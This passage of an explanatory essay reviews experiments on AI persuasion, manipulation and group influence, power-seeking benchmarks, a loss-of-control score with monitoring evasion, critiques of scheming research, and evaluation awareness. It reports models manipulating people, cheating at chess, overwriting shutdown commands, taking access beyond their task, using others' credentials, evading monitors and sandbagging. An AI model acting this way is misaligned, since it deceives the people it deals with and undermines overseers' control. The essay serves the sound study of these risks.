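One explanation is that some techniques backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These effects could partly cancel out. But the link doesn't prove that appeals to fear and guilt put people off, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many links without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

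Another explanation is that ordinary arguments produced most of the persuasion in both conditions, which would fit the British finding about factual claims. A persuader who knows the subject may sway just as many people without lying.

The count of manipulative replies is uncertain. The checking model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on difficult ones. Human experts also had trouble agreeing with the model, or with ordinary people, about the hard cases. These errors could obscure the relation between techniques and success, but they probably don't explain a difference as large as that between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent.

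Instructions to manipulate did make the model better at changing people's choice of supplement and at strengthening their preference for a fund. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude only that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success. Someone testing for control therefore can't estimate a system's influence by counting its manipulative tactics, because a system that uses few may still influence people, and a clumsy system that uses many may convince few.

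The 8.8 per cent figure is also some evidence of the model's propensity to manipulate, since nobody had asked it to use those techniques, though it did have a goal that required it to win people over. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to use them and 22.3 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. When the researchers asked the model just to help the participant decide, the figure fell to 1.9 per cent. Most of the unrequested manipulation seems to have come from giving the model a side to argue for.

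### From one person to a group

People in groups also influence each other, so a system might control a group by winning over a majority, or just the two members everyone else follows.

An early experiment with groups used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. They are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

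Cicero needed other players' help to do this, so the result is better evidence of influence than a win at chess. But its score combines persuasion with good planning, and a player who moved armies very well could win without persuading anyone. To separate the two, a tester could block Cicero's messages in some games and compare how often its neighbours supported it with and without them. The league was also anonymous, so Cicero's opponents had no reason to treat it differently from anyone else.

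People are unlikely to spot an AI in a group. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI agents, and gave them tasks such as ranking items for survival. Afterwards, people identified 32 per cent of the AI agents as AI, but also 28 per cent of the humans. They trusted agents that supported them about as much as human teammates, but trusted agents that contradicted them somewhat less. An undisclosed agent could therefore pass as a group member and earn trust by being agreeable.

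A hidden agent could also have a purpose of its own. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), two people and an AI agent discuss a series of tasks, each with a hidden preference, and the people don't know that the agent has one. This would make a good control test if the researchers drew the agent's preference at random, as in the trial with the housing cooperatives, and added groups in which the agent had no preference.

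Several agents can also form a majority, which a single human persuader cannot. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which one person discusses a topic with three AI agents. In one version all three disagree with the person throughout, in another only one does, and in a third a single dissenting agent gradually persuades the others. The person records an opinion and a level of confidence after each of four rounds. Agreement among three strangers is usually better evidence than one stranger's opinion, but this does not hold when the same company runs all three.

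### When agents outnumber people

AI agents can redirect a group without being told to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Groups of people usually settle on a shared description in this game. The researchers varied the share of agents in the group from none to three quarters.

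When one player in eight was an agent, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in all-human groups, because the agents tended to adopt the people's way of speaking. When agents made up a third of the group, agreement fell by 23 per cent, and at half it was still 14.5 per cent lower. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the descriptions followed the agents' way of speaking. Human-led groups described the shape with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups preferred "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

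The agents had an advantage because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less. Even when they made up a third of the group, they supplied about 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions. People resisted wording that they thought came from an AI, but accepted it as it became the group's usual wording. Telling the agents to be more stubborn increased their influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. This suggests that an agent has to give way a little at first to lead a group.

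Chen and colleagues compared the mixed groups with all-human groups, but a test for social control would also need a comparison with human groups in which most people already shared a vocabulary, such as a team of geometry teachers. A three-quarters majority will probably get its way about what to call a shape, especially if its members already talk alike, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to AI. The players also had no reason to care whether the shape was called a rabbit, and might have resisted more if they were deciding on a budget.

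### Bargaining with an AI label

People bargain harder when money is at stake, at least against opponents they believe to be AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds, with real money depending on the result. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 players were human.

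In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less than the others. The others made them lower opening offers and left them out of the final deal slightly more often (16.5 per cent of rounds against 11.8). Most of the gap came from their smaller shares when they were included. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as bargaining on behalf of a person.

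Since no AI took part, the experiment measures resistance to the label, not how well a real system would bargain. It suggests that an openly identified AI would start at a disadvantage, at least in a game like this one. This may not be true of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less convincing. Perhaps people can accept a good argument from anyone but are less willing to share money with a machine. Either way, a test for social control would have to try the system both with and without a label, because a system that needs to hide what it is has less dependable power.

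### What kind of power this is

Several of these experiments measure power in Dahl's sense, because they compare what people do with and without an attempt to influence them. In the DeepMind study, M is 0.10 (0.62 − 0.52) for investing the bonus and just under 0.07 for signing the petition. Both figures are measured against people who read one-sided cards, so the effect compared with no influence at all could be larger.

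The British political experiments have a neutral control group, which is closer to Dahl's comparison, but they measure opinions instead of actions. An average gain of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that one person in five moved by 65 and nobody else moved. These patterns might affect a vote very differently. The donation experiment is easier to interpret. The AI's M for getting someone to give anything was 0.06 higher than a canvasser's.

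In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments back to test whether the influence had lasted, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on opinion had shrunk considerably, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. For a system to have dependable power over a group, its influence would have to last longer than this, or the system would have to keep renewing it.

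Repeated contact might renew an AI's influence. A persuader in these experiments usually had one conversation with someone on a given subject, while a chatbot that someone uses every day has hundreds of chances. The two experiments with many rounds had different results. People in the description game gradually accepted wording they had at first resisted, but in the bargaining game the penalty for the AI label showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds. This may be because people give something up when they accept a smaller share, but not when they accept a word.

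The researchers paid people to have these conversations, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing the pension age with a stranger, and those who did would also hear from the opposing campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reaching people may matter more than persuading them. They also point out that if both campaigns used equally good AI, much of the power could pass to the companies that supply it, which could decide what their models can be used to argue for.

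The largest omission is the AI's ability to compel people. A participant who ignored the AI kept the whole £1 and suffered no other consequence, so Bachrach and Baratz would call the AI's effect influence rather than power. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's choices, and test only manipulation.

Only the two games let players penalise each other for refusing. In Diplomacy, a player who turns down a neighbour's alliance may lose territory, and in the bargaining game, a player who holds out for more may end up with nothing. Putting a real AI system in one of the three bargaining seats would be a small step from persuasion towards compulsion. Researchers could compare its earnings with those of a person in the same seat, and see whether the other two players gave in to its demands or joined forces against it.

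## Tests for power-seeking and loss of control

The persuasion experiments mostly measured how well AI systems can persuade people when told to. In a test for power-seeking, the tester gives the system some other goal, such as finishing a game, and records how much power it gathers along the way. This comes closer to measuring the system's propensity to seek power. Some researchers have also tried to estimate how close a system is to loss of control, the point at which people could stop it only with great difficulty or not at all.

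### Power in adventure games

An early example is MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes between them. The player reads a scene, picks one of several actions and moves on to another scene. The games award points and achievements for progress, and each action also has labels for three kinds of conduct:

- **Power** is the player's ability to influence the world. It has four sources: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and social influence.
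- **Violations** are acts such as stealing, spying, killing and deceiving. There are thirteen types.
- **Disutility** is the number of scenes in which the player leaves other characters worse off.

Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to score points also tended to seek power and behave badly. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and the other scores relative to a player that chooses at random, which gets 100.

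| Player | Points | Power | Violations | Disutility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a "conscience" | 28 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 13 | 101 | 104 | 98 |

The "conscience" is a second program that predicts which actions are harmful and makes them less attractive to the agent during training. It reduced the agent's lead in points over the random player by about a tenth, but its extra power by about nine tenths. Much of the first agent's power-seeking therefore seems to have been unnecessary for its score in these games, although Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that keeping options open often helps an agent.

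The language model, a small version of Llama 2, played no better than chance, so its low power score probably reflects weak play more than restraint. A tester who reported only the power score would miss this, and the model would look well behaved.

The power score also adds up what happens in every scene, so a player that survives longer has more time to gather power and do harm. This may explain part of the trained agent's high power score but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the agent with a conscience earned nearly as many points with far less power.

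An agent with a low power score may also be more deceptive. Mujtaba and colleagues found that when they steered agents away from killing and power-seeking, deception and spying tended to increase. The games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence, so an agent that gives up violence may choose to lie. This trade-off matters when testing for control over people, since deception may be a more effective means of control than violence.

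MACHIAVELLI is not a test of social control. Its definition of power includes physical energy, so a hermit who builds a windmill gains power without gaining any over other people. The games' writers also scripted the characters' responses, so the test can't show whether a real person would have given in.

### Bad games and unnecessary theft

Later researchers began counting bad behaviour in each game separately rather than relying on averages across games. Suppose one agent steals once in each of 100 games, while another steals 100 times in one game and never in the other 99. Both average one theft per game. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) argues that such averages can't distinguish an ethical agent from one that is "ethical on average". In a survival game called Craftax, four training methods looked the same on averages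 but clearly different when the researchers counted violations game by game. Counting this way matters even more for power than for theft, because an agent that seizes control in one game out of 100 can't make up for it by behaving well in the rest.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation that distinguishes taking energy to survive from taking more than is needed. Four agents use energy every turn and drop out permanently if they have none left. Each turn, they can take up to 5 units from a shared battery, or 10 from a power grid that they are forbidden to use because drawing from it harms people. They can also give each other energy. In some versions, every agent starts with enough to survive without taking any.

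These well-supplied versions are a useful control because an agent that uses the grid only when it is about to run out may be trying to survive. Using the grid with plenty in reserve is better evidence that the agent takes resources whenever it can. But the instructions call using the grid "a major ethical violation", so the simulation partly tests whether an agent respects a clear warning, and opportunities to gain power outside a simulation rarely come with one.

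### Putting loss of control into one number

Nobody can safely cause a real loss of control to see whether a test predicted it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore measure the conditions that might lead to one. They borrow an idea from criminology, that serious harm usually needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. Their score has three factors:

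- **Misaligned motive (M)** covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- **Harm-enabling capability (C)** covers working without human help, carrying out cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Monitoring evasion (E)** covers five ways in which a system might notice oversight, hide from it or interfere with it.

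Huang and colleagues measure these 13 aspects with 29 tasks. Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more risk. They average the task scores to get a score for each aspect, then average the aspect scores to get a score for each factor.

Power-seeking is only one of the 13 aspects. One of its two tasks has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about what the model would do if it had a chance to gain power and no particular job to finish. In the other, the model plans how to complete tasks under increasing pressure, and scores higher if it proposes gathering resources or power early on. M is an average of five aspects, so a rise from 0 to 1 on power-seeking would raise M by only 0.2. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to power-seeking, although the separate score for that aspect may be useful.

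One of the stranger tasks, which makes up half of the curiosity score, measures how often a model asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous. By this measure, if a travel agent asked whether a customer meant Birmingham in England or in Alabama, the question would count as slight evidence of a misaligned motive.

### Why the factors are multiplied

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors to get the final score:

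LoC = M × C × E

To see why they don't add them, imagine three programs that manage a company's accounts. The first often tries to move money it shouldn't and knows how, but the auditors catch it every time. The second could steal and might well get away with it, but never tries. The third is moderately inclined to steal, moderately able to and moderately good at avoiding the auditors.

| Program | M | C | E | Average | Product |
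| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy thief | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest expert | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

All three have the same average, but only the all-rounder is likely to get away with the money. Adding the scores lets a high score on one factor make up for a zero on another, whereas multiplying them treats all three factors as necessary.

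Multiplying the three factors can make the result look reassuringly small. A model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125. Huang and colleagues describe their 13 models' scores, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, as below a substantial level. Taking cube roots puts the models at about 0.39 to 0.55 per factor, which looks much less reassuring. The score is also not a probability, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17 per cent chance of losing control. Without evidence about where danger begins, the scores can at best rank the models.

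Huang and colleagues multiply the factors but average the aspects within each one, which brings back part of the problem they were trying to avoid. A model that scored 1 on one method of evasion and 0 on the other four would have an E of 0.2, even though that one method might be all it needed. For evasion, the highest aspect score might be a better measure than the average.

The formula also misses control that a system exercises openly. Suppose a system runs a country's loans in full view of everyone, and the banks can no longer manage without it. It doesn't need to evade monitoring, so its E could be 0. Its loss-of-control score would then be 0 too, even though people might find it very hard to take back control. In Pettit's terms, it could dominate borrowers without hiding anything from them.

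### What the score found

The most capable models did not always have the highest scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure in simulated tests, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. Models were generally much better at recognising their situation, including any monitoring (average score 0.71), than at interfering with it (0.21).

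Three of Alibaba's Qwen models could run with or without a step-by-step reasoning mode. Turning it on raised M by 18 to 33 per cent, mostly because the models favoured AI more. This isolates the effect of the reasoning mode fairly well, since each model was compared with itself, but it covers only one model family.

### How well the score predicts failure

To check the score, Huang and colleagues put the models through 400 test cases in isolated computer environments. They wrote 20 scenarios and made 20 versions of each. A model failed a case if it carried out a harmful action specified in advance and a monitor, GPT-4.1, didn't catch it.

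Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This is impressive, but 13 is a small number of models. A standard approximation shows how uncertain the figure is:

1. Convert the correlation *r* with the formula *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). For 0.84, *z* is about 1.22.
2. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(13 − 3), or about 0.32.
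3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for *z* of about 0.60 to 1.84.
4. Convert these back into correlations, which gives about 0.54 to 0.95.

So the relation could be nearly perfect or only moderate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 13 models as independent, but five are Qwen models, which are likely to resemble each other.

Predicting which model will fail in which scenario is harder. For this, Huang and colleagues used only the three aspects that matched the scenario, one from each factor, and the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.57. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation it accounts for, so that share fell from about 71 per cent to about 32 per cent. The score is therefore better at picking out risky models than at predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

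The 400 cases also cover just 20 situations, because the 20 versions of each scenario differ only in surface details. Power-seeking is the motive in only four of the situations, and most of the harm across all 20 is to files, programs and other AI agents. The check therefore gives a model few chances to show how well it can control people.

The most serious weakness is that the scenarios come from the same list of 13 aspects as the score. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion. A high correlation between the score and the scenario results shows that the aspects still matter in combination. But it can't show whether the list leaves out something important, because the scenarios would leave it out too.

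One copy of GPT-4.1 was the monitor, and another, with access to the full record of the model's actions, judged whether the harmful action had happened. If GPT-4.1 has a blind spot, both copies may share it.

A more independent check would use different monitors and judges, some of them human, and scenarios written by people who had never seen the 13 aspects. The researchers would publish their predictions for new models before anyone tested those models. They would also compare the product with simpler predictors, such as the average of the factors or a general capability score. If the average predicted failures just as well, only theory would support multiplying the factors. Even with these checks, a model might behave differently outside the simulation.

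Huang and colleagues have one piece of evidence that goes beyond correlation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to do better on the three motives where it had scored worst: self-preservation, favouring AI and sycophancy. Its failure rate on the 400 cases, which they kept separate from the training examples, fell from 32 to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the untrained model's rate to 30 per cent, and the two measures together lowered the rate to 22 per cent.

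This suggests that the motives have some effect on failures. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also trained the model on the same number of general safety examples, since any safety training might have helped. Adding curiosity and power-seeking to the training didn't reduce failures further, and it made the model worse at mathematics, coding and other ordinary tasks.

### Lessons from a chimp

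In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed first for the water and then for the bird. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

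In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI scheming is in danger of repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a system to have. The researchers say that work on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that suggests more intention than the experiments support.

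Two of their examples concern behaviour that researchers have used as a proxy for power-seeking, the first being cheating at chess. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this counts as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although a model that makes such a move may simply be bad at chess.

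The second example is resisting shutdown. Researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that models in experiments like this may just be following conflicting instructions inconsistently. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would see it as a threat to humanity if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other.

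The dessert comparison is a good test of whether the behavior seems alarming only because of the frightening story around it. It is less convincing when the instructions don't conflict. Some of the models overwrote the command even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to. That is at least disobedience, as it would be if a waiter kept recommending the wrong dessert after being told to stop.

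Huang and colleagues avoid the first complaint because they count failures over hundreds of cases and decide in advance what a failure is. The complaint about controls still applies. In one of their published examples, the model's instructions tell it to keep a secret copy of a file it is supposed to delete. A model that keeps the copy may have a misaligned motive, or it may be following instructions. The researchers could run the same case with a cake recipe as the file. If models hid the recipe just as often, the test would mainly be measuring obedience.

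### How researchers have replied

In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the blogger harrymayne1 reports that some people thought the paper summed up problems researchers had complained about for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. He finds its main recommendations hard to argue with, and suspects that the real disagreement is partly about how far the criticisms apply.

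One reason to think they apply less widely is that some testers are only looking for a counterexample. If a developer claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single clear case refutes the claim without a control group. Summerfield and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. Both sides have a point, because one case can be enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing a propensity takes many cases.

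Another objection is that a system capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues agree that there is a risk but think it is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. This is reassuring only if the right people are giving the instructions. If a perfectly obedient system were able to manipulate a whole town, a corrupt mayor could use it to do so.

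Some researchers would accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is so great. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a danger shouldn't change how anyone judges the evidence for it. But waiting for proof before taking precautions would be odd. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings without first concluding that there is a fire. Researchers can likewise recommend precautions on weak evidence, provided they say the evidence is weak.

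Summerfield and colleagues concede more to the objection that AI is changing too fast for slow, careful studies. Apes' abilities stayed much the same while researchers argued about them, but a new AI model may replace the old one before researchers finish an experiment with every possible control. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes justified, but think the field favours speed too much.

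### One action, several motives

Even a well-documented action can leave the motive unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Someone who knew only about a break-in like this could just as easily attribute it to theft, curiosity or a bid for power.

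An agent counts as seeking power here if it takes more access than its task and authorisation allow, whatever its motive. The motive still helps predict whether it will stop once it has a better score.

A tester can separate some of these motives by changing what the agent has to gain. Suppose an agent breaks into a locked folder in 40 of 100 trials when the folder contains the scoring rules. The tester then gives it the rules at the start and leaves the folder locked. If the break-ins fall to 2 in 100, the agent was probably breaking in to get the rules. If they stay near 40, it had another reason, and the tester can next remove whatever else the folder offers, such as passwords to other machines.

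## Why a test for domination is hard to define and to check

Researchers can change what is in a locked folder to help explain why an agent broke into it. Finding out whether an agent could dominate people is harder, and a hypothetical test helps show why.

A committee of five meets online to choose one of ten applications for a community grant. Beforehand, the tester secretly draws one application at random and tells one member to get the committee to choose it. That member may be an ordinary person, a professional negotiator or an AI system posing as a person. The committee chooses the drawn application in 20 per cent of runs with an ordinary person, 45 per cent with a negotiator and 60 per cent with an AI.

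An application drawn at random from ten would win one time in ten if nobody promoted it, however popular some of the others were. By Dahl's measure, M is therefore 0.10 for the ordinary person, 0.35 for the negotiator and 0.50 for the AI. The AI clearly has influence over these committees, but saying that it "can dominate" anyone is a much bigger claim.

### Office, resources and defences

The test result depends on both the system and the people it deals with, because control is a relation between them. Suppose the tester repeats the runs with the hidden member as chair, who decides which applications the committee discusses first and for how long. The ordinary person now succeeds in 50 per cent of runs and the AI in 70. The AI argues as well as before, but its lead has fallen from 40 points to 20 because the chair's powers help them both. A tester who ran only one version might report the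 lead in that version as the AI's advantage over people.

Seniority can have a similar effect. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment on groups of three senior members and one junior, where the minority may keep quiet. The researchers assigned the roles at random. Otherwise, more confident people might have ended up as seniors, and the effect of the role could not have been separated from that of the person.

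The same experiment gave the groups an AI devil's advocate that produced counterarguments. Participants had to think slightly harder, but they were more satisfied and the atmosphere was more flexible. This suggests that the committee test is worth running with a devil's advocate, although it doesn't show that one would stop a determined member from getting their way. If adding one cut the tested AI's success rate from 60 per cent to 35, the original figure would apply only to committees without a devil's advocate.

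Every ability depends on conditions, but that doesn't make it impossible to test. A car takes longer to stop on ice, so people who test brakes report the speed and the surface. A test for domination could report its conditions too, but varying them would soon require a lot of people. Three offices, three budgets and three kinds of defence make 27 versions of the test. With 100 runs of each and four new people in every run, the tester would need 10,800 people for the AI alone. Committees, unlike roads, can also react to the test, and those that heard about hidden members would probably change their rules.

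Even a success rate of 100 per cent would not establish domination in Pettit's sense. To test for domination, the tester could add a second meeting, where the other four members learn about the assignment and may reverse the decision or expel the hidden member. If they reverse 50 of the AI's 60 victories, it has little power over the committee. If they want to reverse the decisions but can't, because the AI now controls the grant account, the case for domination is much stronger.

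### Compared with whom

The tester can hire professional negotiators to provide a baseline for committees, but there is no similar group to hire for dominating a society. Few people have ever done it, and those with the most talent for it may be reluctant to take part in a study. Most of those who succeeded had an army or a party behind them, and nobody can rerun their careers to see how much was luck.

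Luck can affect the committee's baseline as well. Suppose the 45 per cent is an average for ten negotiators who played ten runs each, and the best of them won seven. This does not prove that at least one human is better than the AI, because if all ten were equally good, with a 45 per cent chance in every run, at least one would still win seven or more about two times in three. The tester should therefore give the best negotiator a new set of runs and use only those results.

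Researchers can get around the missing baseline by testing smaller tasks that many people attempt and then calculating what success at many of them would require. Suppose that dominating a town means persuading ten committees like this one, and that the result with one committee doesn't affect the others. The AI's chance of persuading all ten at the first attempt is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. If it can try each committee up to three times, its chance with each is 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 93.6 per cent, and its chance with all ten is about 52 per cent.

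| Attempts at each committee | AI wins all ten | Negotiator wins all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Up to three | 52% | 16% |

So the same 60 per cent could mean almost no chance of success or a slightly better than even chance. Which it is depends on whether a failed attempt alerts people, and a test with a fresh committee each time doesn't measure that. The committees probably wouldn't be independent either. Winning over one might bring money or allies for the next, or make the next one suspicious.

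### The unreliable judge

In Turing's test, a judge's mistake counts as a success for the machine. In a test for domination, it can hide the result.

Suppose that after each of the AI's victories, the tester asks the other four members who influenced the decision most. Each can name any of the four members besides themselves, so a guess would pick the AI 25 per cent of the time. If they name it only 10 per cent of the time, it has probably let others take the credit for its influence, because the tester already knows that it got its way more often than anyone else. A score based on the members' answers would fall as the AI got better at this. Researchers can at least measure how much influence people notice, as Chen and colleagues did when they asked participants how far AI had led their group to its final description.

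An outside assessor has less at stake but reads the same messages. If the AI has made an excellent case for a new bandstand, the assessor may decide that any sensible committee would have funded it and that nobody steered this committee.

The committee test doesn't need a judge to decide whether the AI achieved its goal, because the tester assigns it an application drawn at random and counts how often that application wins. This is an advantage over asking people whether they feel controlled. The method doesn't help outside the experiment, where nobody has assigned the AI a goal and observers have to guess what its goal was.

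Counting wins also can't separate honest persuasion from lies, so someone has to read the messages. The tester can check the readers by mixing in meetings where nobody had a secret assignment. If the readers report manipulation in 40 per cent of the AI's meetings and 35 per cent of the others, most of what they call manipulation is probably ordinary committee behaviour.

### Control that no system seeks

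The committee test assumes that one member is trying to get its way, but people could also lose control without any such member. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the main systems that run society. They think current trends and incentives might be enough to cause this, even without hostile AI systems.

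Suppose the committee has no hidden member, but all five people ask AI assistants which application is best and usually follow the advice. The assistants come from different companies, and none is biased towards any application. M cannot be calculated, because there is no assigned application. Yet the committee may no longer be deciding much for itself.

To detect this, the tester could assign preferences to the people instead. Before each meeting, three members learn that one application, drawn at random, would pay for repairs to their own street. The committee chooses that application in 70 per cent of runs without assistants and in 30 per cent with them. The members have lost influence over the result, although no assistant was seeking it. This loss may not be bad, since the assistants may have stopped three people from spending public money on themselves. The tester would need to try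 clearly unselfish preferences before concluding that the committee had lost something worth keeping.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts of gradual disempowerment and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People might regain their influence if progress stalled, or if they noticed the drift and took decisions back. The paper describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' account as effectively irreversible, and a small test could check one part of this. The tester would take the committee's assistants away after a year and see whether its 30 per cent returned to 70. If it didn't, the members might have forgotten how to compare applications themselves.

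Even if every AI system on the market scored only 20 per cent in the committee test, that would not show that people were still in charge, because the test examines one system at a time and misses a process that involves many. It would be unfair to reject the test for that reason. A breathalyser is useful even though it can't detect a tired driver.

### An event nobody can stage

A weather forecaster can soon check whether forecasts of a 60 per cent chance of rain are accurate, because it rains often. To check the committee test in the same way, researchers would need to see whether systems with high scores went on to dominate people more often than systems with low scores. They can't let that happen in order to collect data, so the loss-of-control score was checked against simulated cases.

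OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an account of how the company checks whether its models behave as intended, says that some failures may be too rare to appear in routine use or too consequential to risk there. Watching ordinary use for rare failures also takes a long time. If each use of a system independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if the AI sat on 300 real committees and never took one over, the risk could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100 per committee. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 committees without a takeover.

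OpenAI searches for rare failures instead of waiting for them. It gives AI auditors a lot of computing power and lets them change a model's task and surroundings, watch what it does and adjust their next attempt accordingly. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An auditor could also search for a committee that the AI beats nearly every time, perhaps one with a tired chair and a tight deadline. This would reveal a weakness, but not how often real committees have it.

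Ethical rules also make domination hard to test, because participants in an experiment must be free to leave and researchers mustn't threaten their jobs or homes. On Lovett's account, people are less dominated when they can leave easily, so an ethical experiment has to remove one of the main things that would make the relationship domination. The committee members, for example, can quit by closing their laptops, which is easier than leaving a job at the only firm in town.

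Car makers deal with a similar problem by using crash-test dummies, and a tester could use simulated people. The tester could first check whether simulated committees reproduce the 20, 45 and 60 per cent from the real ones, and trust them with harsher scenarios only if they did. Even then, the simulated people might stop behaving like real ones in the harsher scenarios. Google DeepMind's manipulation study gives some reason for caution, because the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques about twice as often with simulated participants as in the policy conversations with real people.

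### When the system recognises the test

The AI might also realise that the committee is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than usual, or sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model could do either to appear less dangerous than it is.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether someone had a real need for the answer or just wanted to see how the AI would respond. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

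The researchers report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

These figures show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers. The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from what a company's users type.

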